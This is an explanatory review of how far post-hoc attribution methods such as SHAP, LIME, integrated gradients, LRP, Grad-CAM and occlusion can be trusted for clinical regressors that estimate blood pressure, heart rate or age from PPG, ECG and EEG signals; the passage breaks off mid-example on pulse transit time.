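# How Far Post-Hoc Explanations Can Be Trusted for Clinical Regression Models on Physiological Signals

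## Predicting clinical measurements from body signals, and what explanations are for

A clinical regressor is a model that estimates a continuous clinical quantity, such as blood pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), from signals that sensors record on the body. A classifier assigns a recording to a category, such as "atrial fibrillation" or "normal rhythm". Regressors are appealing because the signals they use can be easier to record than the quantity itself. The standard way to follow blood pressure from beat to beat is a catheter in an artery, and a cuff gives a reading only when it inflates, but an optical sensor in a watch can record all day.

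Many of the most accurate regressors are deep neural networks, whose thousands or millions of parameters have no individual meaning. When such a network predicts 128 mmHg from a recording, nobody can tell from the parameters why it did not predict 110. Post-hoc explanation methods are meant to answer that question after training, without changing the model. Most produce attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction.

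| Signal | What the sensor records | Typical targets |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | Voltage from the heart's electrical activity, often through twelve leads | Share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out per beat (%); blood potassium (mmol/L) |
| Photoplethysmography (PPG) | Light passing through or returning from the skin, which varies with blood volume | Systolic and diastolic blood pressure (mmHg) |
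| Remote PPG | The same pulse, from tiny colour changes in video of the face | Heart rate (beats per minute) |
| Electroencephalogram (EEG) | Voltage at the scalp, mostly from the brain | Age (years) |
| Continuous glucose monitoring | Glucose in the fluid under the skin, every few minutes | Glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead (mg/dL or mmol/L) |

Age is worth predicting even though most patients can state it, because a predicted age well above the true one may point to neurological disease, as Hajhassani, Graignic and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Artifact Removal in EEG Age Prediction*. Glucose forecasting is unusual because its input is already in the units of the target, so the patient's last reading is a fair first guess.

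### From a pulse wave to a pressure

A typical input is a 10-second window of PPG from VitalDB, a public collection of recordings from surgical patients. At 125 samples per second, the window is a list of 1,250 numbers covering about ten heartbeats. Before the signal reaches a model, software typically filters it, corrects slow drift, rescales it and deals with stretches spoiled by movement. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Diagnostics Using Photoplethysmography (PPG)* (Joshi, Saraboji and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as common. The network then computes one or two numbers from the 1,250. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025), a single network outputs both systolic pressure (the peak in each beat) and diastolic pressure (the low point). During training, each window is paired with the pressures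 that an arterial catheter measured over the same seconds, and an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between its outputs and those measurements.

No step in that chain measures pressure. The sensor records how much light comes back, which depends on how much blood is in the tissue. Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG*, trace the link to pressure through the Moens–Korteweg equation for the speed of the pulse wave:

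v = √(E h / 2 r ρ)

Here E is the elastic modulus of the artery wall (its stiffness), h the wall's thickness, r the artery's radius and ρ the density of blood. Arteries stiffen as pressure rises, so the wave travels faster and its reflections from the small vessels return sooner. This changes the shape of the pulse, so the shape carries some information about pressure. But age, medication, a cold hand or a tighter watch strap can alter the same shape without any change in pressure, and two people with similar pulse waves can have different pressures.

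### Hand-made features and raw samples

Older regressors use features of the pulse that people choose in advance. An algorithm finds landmarks in each beat, such as the onset, the systolic peak and the dicrotic notch (a small dip around the closing of the aortic valve). It computes features such as rise time, width and area from them, and passes these few numbers to a regression model. A physiologist can explain what each feature means, but computing it depends on finding the landmarks. Potail and colleagues point out that the notch is often missing at the wrist and that pulse width changes with heart rate. A deep network doesn't need landmarks because it learns its own features from all 1,250 raw samples. Bench and colleagues see this as an advantage because nobody has to guess the right formula beforehand.

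*Report on developing methods based on existing supervised machine learning* (2026), from the European measurement-science project QUMPHY, compares the two approaches on VitalDB with identical data splits. One test set contains new windows from 1,293 patients who were also in the training data, and the other contains windows from 144 patients who were not. The table gives the average error for systolic pressure in mmHg.

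| Model | Input | Patients also in training | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | None | 10.72 (patient's own median) | 14.87 (training median) |
| Large convolutional network, best variant | Raw samples | 7.99 | 12.27 |
| Small convolutional network | Raw samples | 11.76 | 12.37 |
| Gaussian process | Hand-made features | 12.22 | 12.90 |
| Small fully connected network | Hand-made features | 13.78 | 14.02 |

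Raw-waveform networks come first in both columns, which is the case for using them. That case is stronger for familiar patients, where the best network beats the best feature model by more than 4 mmHg, than for new patients, where the lead is about 0.6 mmHg. QUMPHY attributed the large networks' advantage with familiar patients mostly to memorised patterns of individual patients. The gap between raw-waveform and feature models is much wider in the project's classification task, detecting atrial fibrillation, where several raw-waveform classifiers reached an area under the curve of 0.85 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect ranking) and one classifier using clinical features reached 0.52.

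An earlier comparison suggests that the lead of raw-waveform models in blood pressure is even more fragile. *A benchmark for machine-learning based non-invasive blood pressure estimation using photoplethysmogram* (González, Hsieh and Chen, 2023) tested eleven regressors on four datasets. On the largest, a raw-waveform network predicted systolic pressure with slightly lower error than a feature model (16.59 vs. 16.85 mmHg). On a set of 218 patients with at most three short recordings each, a feature model did better (13.06 vs. 13.62 mmHg). Raw waveforms can therefore improve predictions, but the advantage depends on the data, and for blood pressure in people the model was not trained on, it has so far been a fraction of a mmHg.

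### What an average error leaves out

The errors above are mean absolute errors. For N predictions ŷ and measured values y,

MAE = (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

Mean absolute error (MAE) is easy to read because it has the same units as the target, but it can hide large errors. Errors of 4, 4, 4 and 4 mmHg give an MAE of 4 mmHg, and so do errors of 1, 1, 1 and 13. For QUMPHY's best network on new patients, the limits that should contain about 95% of errors lie roughly 30 mmHg either side of a small bias. A prediction of 120 mmHg is therefore compatible with a true systolic pressure anywhere from about 90 to 150. Only 26% of the network's predictions fell within 5 mmHg of the catheter reading.

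An MAE also needs a baseline for comparison. González and colleagues divide it by the MAE of a predictor that always outputs the training mean. On their data, several networks scored 100% or higher, meaning they were no more accurate than that predictor. Public datasets contain mostly normal blood pressures, so a model that pulls every prediction toward the middle can have an acceptable MAE and still fail on the hypertensive patients who need treatment.

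A low, evenly spread error does not show which properties of the signal produced the predictions. Potail and colleagues describe a well-known network, PPG2ABP, with a systolic MAE of 5.73 mmHg. A later inspection of its code found that the training and test sets contained overlapping windows from the same patients. A network can do well on such a test by recognizing a patient's pulse and returning that patient's usual pressure. The MAE alone cannot show whether PPG2ABP did this or learned a real relation between pulse shape and pressure.

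EEG age regressors have the same problem. Scalp electrodes also pick up eye movements, muscle tension and the heartbeat, all of which can help predict age. Hajhassani and colleagues tried nine automatic cleaning methods on three networks. Two methods lowered the error, the better of them from 10.04 to 9.27 years on average. The other seven barely changed the error or raised it. Hajhassani and colleagues acknowledge that performance alone cannot show whether cleaning that made predictions worse had removed brain activity or a useful artefact.

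### Explaining afterwards, and building to be read

One way to avoid the puzzle is to build a model that people can read. Finzel (2025), in *Current methods in explainable artificial intelligence and future prospects for integrative physiology*, calls explanations from such a model ante hoc, and those from an external tool applied to a finished opaque model post hoc. A linear regression on five waveform features is a simple example of a readable model. Each coefficient is the change in the prediction, in mmHg, per unit of its feature, and the coefficients are the whole model. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend post-hoc methods but still advise a simple readable model wherever one will do. QUMPHY point out that even with readable inputs such as pulse features, a complex algorithm can be as opaque overall as a network on raw samples,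 and it then needs post-hoc explanation too.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as 128 mmHg for a particular patient at a particular moment. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, often by summarising local explanations over many patients, but these summaries can mislead. If pulse width adds 8 mmHg to the prediction in half the patients and subtracts 8 mmHg in the other half, its average attribution is zero, even though it affects every patient's prediction. Averaging the absolute values gives 8 mmHg but hides the fact that the effect reverses between the two groups.

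### Faithful, plausible, stable, useful

People may mean different things by a "good" explanation. One is faithfulness, which means that the explanation agrees with what the model computes. The usual check is a perturbation test, which alters the high-scoring parts of the input and measures how far the prediction moves. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (Chen and Nordling, 2026) applies such a test to a regressor that recovers the pulse wave from face video, and measures the effect as the mean absolute error (MAE) between the waveforms predicted before and after the change.

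Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what clinicians or physiologists expect. It can be measured by comparing an explanation map with textbook knowledge, without experimenting on the model. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) scores maps from ECG classifiers by how well they match the regions named in diagnostic guidelines. It expressly makes no claim about faithfulness, for the fair reason that cutting pieces out of an ECG produces signals unlike any real recording, so a change in the output may have causes other than the missing piece.

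Neither property guarantees that the prediction is good. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026) tests whether the quality of the explanation correlates with the quality of the heart rate estimate across clips. It measures explanation quality with a faithfulness score and the share of attribution that falls on skin. Of 252 correlations, 186 were weaker than 0.10.

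Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes, such as a trace of noise in the signal. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) measures stability as the similarity between repeated attributions for an ECG model that outputs a risk score, not a physical measurement. The paper treats stable attributions as a sign of genuine model behaviour, which seems too generous, because a method that drew the same map for every patient would be perfectly stable but explain nothing.

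An explanation is useful to a clinician if it helps them make a better decision, for instance by showing when to distrust the predicted value. Its usefulness depends on the reader and on the input. Cinà and colleagues observe that a doctor can judge a prediction based on body mass index and glucose, because each has a clear meaning, while a highlighted patch of an image does not show which feature of that patch the model used. Raw waveforms seem closer to images in this respect, because forty highlighted samples on the upstroke of a pulse could indicate its slope, height or timing.

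A hypothetical example shows how an explanation map can look medically plausible and still be unfaithful to the model. Suppose an explanation method gives high scores wherever the signal is steep, whatever the model. On a PPG window, it highlights the systolic upstroke, which a cardiologist would find plausible because the upstroke reflects how the heart ejects blood. But flattening the upstroke changes the prediction by only 1 mmHg, while rescaling the whole pulse, as a looser strap would, changes it by 15 mmHg. The network depends on the pulse's amplitude, but the map shows only where the signal is steep.

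*Predicting age from resting-state scalp EEG signals with deep convolutional neural networks* (Khayretdinova, Shovkun and colleagues, 2022) describes an age regressor trained on raw EEG from 1,274 people, which may be a real example of the opposite case. According to *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in aging clock models* (2023), the regressor's attribution maps gave weight to the frontal electrodes, which sit near the eyes and may pick up their movement. A neurologist hoping for a measure of brain ageing could dismiss such a map as nonsense. But if eye movements did drive the predictions, the map would be faithful and the fault would lie in the model. The frontal signal may instead have come from the brain, and the map alone does not show which.

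### Advice, audit and discovery

Which of these properties matters most depends on what the explanation is for. At the bedside, the clinician weighs the explanation of a single prediction alongside the examination and laboratory results, and may reject the prediction if the explanation presents a worrying result as harmless. A plausible but unfaithful map is especially dangerous here because it can lead the clinician to trust the model without good reason, and Cinà and colleagues concede that people more readily believe explanations that match their own views. One objection collected in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* is that an explanation aimed at manufacturers and auditors may give a doctor almost no insight. Bedside use is nevertheless the basis for the common claim, repeated by QUMPHY, that interpretability is critical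 to clinical adoption.

Developers, regulators or trial planners use explanations to audit a model before deployment. They can examine thousands of predictions, run perturbation tests and retrain the model. An implausible map is worth investigating at this stage because it may reveal a sensor artefact or leaked patient identity, and the team can still drop a bad model before it reaches patients. An auditor who kept only the explanation methods that produce medically plausible maps would discard those most likely to find a fault.

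Scientific discovery is the most demanding use of explanations. Finzel hopes that explanations will help physiologists combine what they already know with what models extract from large datasets. If a network predicts blood pressure from some overlooked detail of the pulse, that detail might be a clue to how arteries work. The explanation would have to be faithful, and the model's dependence on the detail would have to reflect something in the body rather than in the dataset. Cinà and colleagues state that explanations describe a model's behaviour and can be read causally only if the model itself is causal. An ordinary regressor is not causal, because it is trained to use any correlation that lowers its error.

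## How the main explanation methods compute their scores

Linear models are the easiest to explain, and Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, introduce attribution with a linear classifier. Their formula also works for a linear regressor, whose prediction is a weighted sum of features. Feature i contributes

Rᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ its value in this patient and x̃ᵢ its value in a reference input. If a model adds 0.1 mmHg per millisecond of pulse width, and a patient's pulse is 40 ms wider than the reference, width contributes 4 mmHg.

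In a deep network, the effect of one part of the signal depends on the rest of the signal, so no fixed coefficient describes it. Every attribution method therefore relies on some extra assumption, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They trace the differences between methods to a few choices, such as how to represent an absent feature or which altered inputs to try.

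Suppose a network predicts blood pressure from two features of the pulse wave, A and B. It predicts 120 mmHg with neither feature, 130 with A alone, 124 with B alone and 140 with both. A alone adds 10 mmHg and B alone adds 4, so the other 6 mmHg of the increase appear only when both are present. The methods differ mainly in how they handle those 6 mmHg.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a prediction, the method adds the features one at a time, credits each with the change it makes, and averages the credits over all possible orders. If feature A is added first, it raises the prediction from 120 to 130 mmHg and gets 10. If feature B is added first, A then raises the prediction from 124 to 140 and gets 16, so A's average is 13. B gets 4 when added first and 10 when added second, for an average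 of 7. The two averages add up to the full 20 mmHg change, and each includes half of the 6 mmHg that appears only when both features are present.

For n features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the prediction with only the features in S present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i. Letzgus and colleagues give the usual argument for this formula, that it alone satisfies four conditions. The scores must add up to the total (completeness), interchangeable features must get equal scores, a feature that never changes the prediction must get zero, and each feature's score for the sum of two models must be the sum of its scores for each model.

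SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies Shapley values to machine learning. A trained network cannot run with part of its input missing, so SHAP fills in absent features from a baseline, often a sample of other patients' data. The choice of baseline affects the scores.

Calculating SHAP scores exactly requires a prediction for every possible set of features, which means four predictions for two features, about a million for twenty, and roughly 10³⁷⁶ for the 1,250 samples of a 10-second PPG window. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 or 20 inputs. SHAP has a fast way to compute exact scores for models built from decision trees, but it has to approximate them for neural networks.

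One approximation samples random feature orders instead of using all of them. For each order, it builds two copies of the input that differ only in whether feature i is present, and takes the difference between the two predictions. The average difference over many orders approaches the Shapley value of feature i.

KernelSHAP uses regression instead. It draws random sets of features to keep, fills in the rest from the baseline and records the network's prediction for each set. Then it fits a linear model in which each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. In the fit, a set of s features has the weight

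π(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of different sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one or nine weighs 70 times as much as a set of five. For the empty and the full set the weight is infinite, so the linear model must match the network exactly there. In the invented case it must therefore give 120 with neither feature and 140 with both. The closest it can then come to the other two predictions is 133 for A alone and 127 for B alone, which again means 13 for A and 7 for B.

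Shaik, Tao and colleagues (2023) applied KernelSHAP to a heart rate regressor in *QXAI*, their framework for explaining predictions of vital signs and physical activity. They trained the regressor on wrist and chest recordings from 15 people, and its mean absolute error was 3.33 beats per minute. The person's activity and the motion sensors had high scores, while the ECG and the optical pulse signal had low ones. The low scores are surprising because both signals show every heartbeat. The input format may explain them, since each record seems to hold one value per sensor, and a single reading does not show the time between beats.

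Shaik and colleagues also estimated Shapley values with random orders, and wrist temperature then had the largest score. Both procedures approximate the same quantity, so the ranking probably changed because of sampling error or a different way of averaging over records. Even the direction of a SHAP score is easy to misread. In explaining one prediction, Shaik and colleagues describe the features in red, in a single sentence, as both negative contributions and pushing the predicted heart rate higher.

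### Local surrogate models

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, but it weights the copies by how close they are to the original. For a physiological signal, the user first cuts the recording into segments. LIME then switches off random segments, for instance by replacing them with a flat line, and runs the network on each copy. A copy z of the input x gets the weight

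π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of the weighted linear fit are the explanation. Finzel describes LIME as a method for classifiers, but it works on a regressor without changes, and the coefficients are then in mmHg. Each explanation needs its own batch of predictions, typically hundreds or thousands, and its own fit.

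LIME's scores need not add up to any fixed total. Suppose σ is set so that each missing feature divides a copy's weight by four. In the invented case, LIME then gives A 14.8 mmHg and B 8.8, a total of 23.6, although the difference to explain is only 20. The copies closest to the original have the most influence on the fit, and in those copies the other feature is usually still present, so A and B each receive most of the shared 6 mmHg. A very large σ would bring the scores back to 13 and 7, and a very small one would push them towards 16 and 10.

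The scores also depend on how the user segments the signal. A one-second segment holds about one heartbeat, so the scores can pick out a beat but cannot separate its upstroke from its dicrotic notch. Shorter segments can split a feature that the network uses as a whole. For example, a network might add 10 mmHg when it finds a complete upstroke and 6 mmHg for a smooth decline later in the beat. With one segment around each, the upstroke ranks first. If a boundary instead falls in the middle of the upstroke, so that removing either half destroys it, and σ is large, each half gets 5 mmHg. The decline then ranks first with 6 mmHg, although the network is unchanged. Finzel warns in general terms that LIME's explanations can vary significantly with how the user defines and perturbs features.

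### Gradients and backward passes

Gradient methods make use of the fact that a neural network is differentiable. The simplest, gradient saliency, scores each sample by

sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

which is how fast the prediction changes when that sample changes slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all 1,250 samples, so the method costs little more than a prediction.

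These scores measure sensitivity, in mmHg per unit of signal, rather than contribution. In the linear model above, the gradient for pulse width is 0.1 for every patient, however wide the pulse is. A gradient can also be close to zero for a very important feature if the network's response to it has levelled off.

Integrated gradients deals with the levelling-off by collecting gradients on the way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

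Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, software computes the gradient at perhaps 50 points along the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the input minus the baseline. In the invented case, suppose A and B fade in gradually, so that the prediction is 120 + 10a + 4b + 6ab, with a and b running from 0 to 1. Along the line, the gradient for A rises from 10 to 16, averaging 13, and the gradient for B rises from 4 to 10, averaging 7. These scores equal the Shapley values here, but the two can differ for more complicated functions. The scores always add up to the prediction for the input minus the prediction for the baseline.

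Fifty gradient calculations take far less computation than 10³⁷⁶ predictions, but they cover only inputs on a single line between the baseline and the pulse being explained. Letzgus and colleagues caution that the explanation may therefore miss important parts of the model's behaviour. If the baseline is a flat signal, the inputs on that line are scaled-down copies of the pulse. Such copies may be rare in the training data, especially if preprocessing rescales every recording to a standard height.

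*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) mentions one use of integrated gradients on a physiological regressor, a small network that reconstructs an ECG from pulse (PPG) and motion signals. The attributions reportedly showed that the network focuses on the P and T waves, the small waves before and after the main spike of each heartbeat. But those waves are part of the ECG, the network's output, and input scores can show only which parts of the PPG and motion signals affect the reconstructed waves.

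Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a sample that equals its baseline value scores zero however the network uses it, and samples far from the baseline tend to get larger scores. *Beyond Local Inspection* found this effect in ECG classifiers, where integrated gradients, two gradient-based versions of SHAP (DeepSHAP and GradSHAP) and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation all shifted attribution towards the tallest waves. Nine of the 13 methods in that comparison matched the regions named in diagnostic guidelines worse than chance for at least one condition. Regressors should show the same shift, since the factor is part of the formula. The tallest wave is the largest change from a flat line, so the shift is not necessarily an error, but it misleads readers who use the map to judge which waveform details the network distinguishes.

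#### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the prediction and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron k distributes its share Rₖ among the neurons j that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) Rₖ

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a prediction backward through the network, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to how much they contributed to its activation. If a neuron is assigned 6 mmHg of the prediction and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2 mmHg. The total stays the same from layer to layer, except for the amount assigned to the network's constant terms. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass. DeepLIFT, a related method, instead passes back the difference between the prediction and the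 network's output for a baseline input.

The user has to choose how to compute zⱼₖ, and the choice changes the map. For common network types, Letzgus and colleagues describe the rule zⱼₖ = aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺), where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the connection weight, and wⱼₖ⁺ is the same weight with negative values set to zero. With γ = 0, the scores equal the gradient times the input and tend to be noisy. Larger values of γ give steadier maps that are closer to Shapley values. Standard LRP distributes the whole output, for example all 128 mmHg, so a regressor also needs a sensible reference.

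#### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer. Each filter k in that layer produces a short series of activations Aₖ(t), one for each of T positions along the signal. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions to get one weight per filter, and then adds up the weighted activations:

wₖ = (1/T) Σₜ ∂f/∂Aₖ(t)

L(t) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(t))

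The map is coarse because convolutional networks usually shorten the signal as it passes through their layers. The last layer of the arrhythmia classifier examined in *Quantifying Explainable AI-introduced signal noise on ECG data with Spectral Entropy* (2026) had only six positions. For a 10-second recording, that would give one score every 1.7 seconds, or about every two heartbeats at a normal resting rate. Software usually stretches the six values into a smooth band of colour over the signal, which looks more detailed but contains no more information.

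Setting negative values to zero makes some sense for a classifier, where the user wants to see the evidence for one class. In a blood pressure regressor, it removes from the map every region that lowers the prediction. The map for a surprisingly low prediction could then be nearly blank.

### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no access to the network's interior. It overwrites one window of the signal at a time, usually with zeros or an average value, and records how far the prediction moves:

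Δ_w = |f(x) − f(x without w)|

The method needs one prediction per window, plus one for the intact signal. In the invented example, removing A lowers the prediction by 16 mmHg and removing B lowers it by 10 mmHg. Both scores include the full 6 mmHg that A and B produce together, so their sum of 26 mmHg counts that effect twice.

Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021), in *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*, built an occlusion method called MIME, mainly for regressors. They tested it on nine networks. Three predicted the blood pressure waveform from ECG and PPG, and three predicted the vibrations of the chest wall from ECG and breathing. The other three classified single ECG beats as healthy or diseased. For blood pressure, the researchers blanked out one entire input signal at a time and measured the error (MAE) on test data, in mmHg:

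| Network | Both signals intact | ECG set to zero | PPG set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 17.63 | 18.96 | 20.01 |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 17.82 | 19.63 | 18.65 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 13.58 | 15.68 | 16.18 |

All three networks learned the same task from the same data, but two lost more accuracy without the PPG and one lost more without the ECG. An explanation of one network therefore cannot explain the others, let alone how the pulse relates to blood pressure.

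The table shows errors against the measured pressure, not how far the predictions moved. A signal can strongly affect the predictions while making them worse. In the chest vibration task, setting the breathing signal to zero lowered the autoencoder's error from 2.07 to 1.95. Breathing clearly influenced that network, but anyone who judges importance by the increase in error would conclude that it did not matter.

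Resta and colleagues also blanked out short windows and measured the change in the predicted waveform. With windows of 25 samples (0.2 seconds), the recurrent network's blood pressure predictions changed more when the ECG was missing than when the PPG was (0.62 vs. 0.52 mmHg). With windows of 125 samples (one second), they changed more when the PPG was missing (1.54 vs. 1.43 mmHg). The differences are small compared with their spread, so this test probably cannot rank the two signals. A short gap in the ECG could alter the predicted pressure for up to two seconds, outlasting the gap itself, because a recurrent network carries information forward in time.

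Resta and colleagues compared MIME with integrated gradients on one of the ECG classifiers. In 68.2% of beats, the two methods picked the same window, or neighbouring ones, as most important. Longer windows make such agreement more likely by chance. Each beat has 187 samples, so two random picks would be the same or neighbouring 34% of the time with 25-sample windows and 63% of the time with 50-sample windows.

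### Attention weights

Some networks contain an attention layer, which computes a weight for each part of the input and then forms a weighted average:

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

c = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the network's internal representation of part j, eⱼ is a score that the network learns to compute, and the later layers take c as input. The weights are positive and add up to 1. They require no extra computation because the network already produces them, and plotting them over the signal gives an attention map.

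An attention weight measures how much of hⱼ enters the average, but not what the later layers do with it, so the map alone does not explain the prediction. Suppose one heartbeat has a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the later layers convert their representations into 1 and 50 mmHg. The first beat then adds 0.8 mmHg to the prediction and the second adds 10 mmHg. In a recurrent network, the representation of each moment already contains information from other moments, so a high weight at one point may reflect something that happened seconds earlier. Attention weights also have no sign, so they cannot show whether a part of the signal raised or lowered the prediction.

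In QXAI, Shaik and colleagues compare attention weights with SHAP scores. They had to train a second heart rate regressor with an attention layer to get the weights, and its MAE was higher than the first's (4.40 vs. 3.33 beats per minute). Any difference between the two explanations could therefore come from either the networks or the methods. Their attention formula, which is the one given above, cannot produce the negative weights they report, so their plots must show something else.

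### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a second signal, as similar as possible to the first, for which the model gives a different answer. For a regressor, the task is to find the x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) subject to |f(x′) − y*| ≤ ε

where d measures how different the signals are, y* is a target prediction chosen by the user, and ε is the tolerance. In the invented case with a target of 130 mmHg, the answer is the same signal without B.

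Most work on counterfactuals concerns classifiers, where the natural target is a different class. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), for example, uses SHAP scores to build counterfactuals for a multi-class ECG classifier. A regressor has no class boundary, so someone has to decide how large a change in the prediction is worth explaining, such as 5 or 20 mmHg.

Counterfactuals avoid the ambiguity of a highlighted upstroke, because a physiologist can compare the original pulse with the altered one and see which property changed. Finding a single counterfactual may take hundreds of predictions. The search also needs a constraint that keeps the signal realistic, because the smallest change that moves a network's output is often a faint noise pattern with no physiological meaning.

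### Which methods researchers use, and how often they test them

SHAP is the most common method in every review that counted how often each method was used. Finzel found it 40 times in physiology papers from 2020 to 2024, compared with 15 for LIME and 4 for LRP. In *Explainable AI in healthcare*, which covers 36 studies, SHAP appears in about 21, Grad-CAM in 12 and LIME in 11. In *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers on prediction from numerical data, eight of them in healthcare, and found SHAP in 35. They left out studies that used only saliency maps, which raises SHAP's share.

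These figures mostly describe classifiers. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) covers 213 heart studies, of which 170 used classifiers and 23 used regressors. The split between classification and regression is more even for wearable devices. *Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics* (Abdelaal, Aupetit and colleagues, 2024) covers 25 studies, of which seven used only regression and three used both regression and classification.

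Few studies test their explanations. Of the 213 that Salih and colleagues reviewed, 92 (43%) did not evaluate them, 79 (37%) compared them with earlier publications, 27 (13%) used some quantitative check and 23 (11%) asked experts. Eight studies used two of these methods. Comparing explanations with the literature tests their plausibility only weakly and does not test their faithfulness. Only one study reported a contradiction with earlier findings, and Salih and colleagues note that researchers can select publications that agree with their results. Tests with users are also rare. Abdelaal and colleagues found them in five of the 25 studies they reviewed, none of which involved clinicians in the tests. Hettikankanamage and colleagues found no structured usability tests with people in the 44 papers they reviewed.

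The table below shows which methods appear with which signals in recent work. The EEG row comes from *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), which lists permutation importance among the usual methods. Permutation importance shuffles one feature across recordings and measures how much accuracy the model loses. The wearables row comes from the review *Wearable Devices and Machine Learning in Cardiovascular Monitoring*. Only the network that reconstructs an ECG is clearly a regressor on raw signals.

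| Signal | Model output | Explanation methods | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | Diagnosis (class) | Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP, GradSHAP, LRP | *Beyond Local Inspection* |
| ECG | Arrhythmia (class) | Grad-CAM, LIME, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and others | *Quantifying Explainable AI-introduced signal noise on ECG data with Spectral Entropy* |
| ECG | Arrhythmia or return of atrial fibrillation (class) | LIME combined with integrated gradients | *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* |
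| ECG | One of several classes | Counterfactuals guided by SHAP | *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* |
| PPG and motion | ECG waveform (continuous) | Integrated gradients | *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* |
| EEG | Depression and other targets (mainly classes) | SHAP, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, permutation importance, occlusion | *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* |
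| ECG and PPG from wearables | Various cardiovascular outputs | Saliency maps, Grad-CAM, SHAP, attention weights | *Wearable Devices and Machine Learning in Cardiovascular Monitoring* |
| Numerical features, many fields | Numbers or classes | Mostly SHAP, then LIME | Hettikankanamage and colleagues |

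## What an attribution means when the output is a measurement

Researchers developed most attribution methods for classifiers, and Letzgus and colleagues argue that regressors need separate treatment. A classifier's decision boundary provides a point of comparison, so an explanation for an atrial fibrillation detector shows why a recording falls on one side of that boundary. A blood pressure regressor has no such boundary. A user might want to know why its prediction of 142 mmHg is above the population average, above a hypertension threshold of 140, or above the same patient's value that morning. Letzgus and colleagues conclude that the user has to choose a reference value and ask, for example, why the prediction is 142 mmHg rather than 128.

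Explaining a classifier for pressures above 140 mmHg, instead of the regression model, could misrepresent how much each feature adds to the pressure. Letzgus and colleagues point out that many functions cross a threshold at the same point but behave differently everywhere else.

### Scores in the unit of the prediction

A classifier's output is usually a probability or an abstract score, so people mostly use its attributions as a picture or a ranking of the inputs. A regressor's attributions can be in mmHg, beats per minute or years, so a clinician can judge whether a contribution of 2 mmHg is large enough to matter.

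Attribution scores are only meaningful in the output's unit if they add up to the prediction minus the reference value, a property called completeness. Shapley values and integrated gradients have this property. A developer can rescale any set of scores to get the right total, but Letzgus and colleagues doubt that the rescaled scores would show what each feature contributed. They recommend checking the total whenever someone implements a method. This check catches programming errors and mismatched baselines, but the total can be correct even when it is wrongly divided among the features.

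Transforming the target for training can also change the unit of the attributions. If developers divide the target by a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, an attribution of 0.5 stands for 10 mmHg. If they take the natural logarithm instead, the conversion to mmHg varies between patients. An attribution of 0.05 then raises the predicted pressure by about 5%, which is 5 mmHg for one patient and 9 mmHg for another. Letzgus and colleagues advise predicting in the original unit for this reason.

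### One patient, four references

Pulse transit time is how long the pulse wave takes to travel between two points on the body, such as the heart and a fingertip. Suppose a linear model uses it together with heart rate:

systolic pressure = 150 − 0.2 × transit time (ms) + 0.4 × heart rate (beats per minute)

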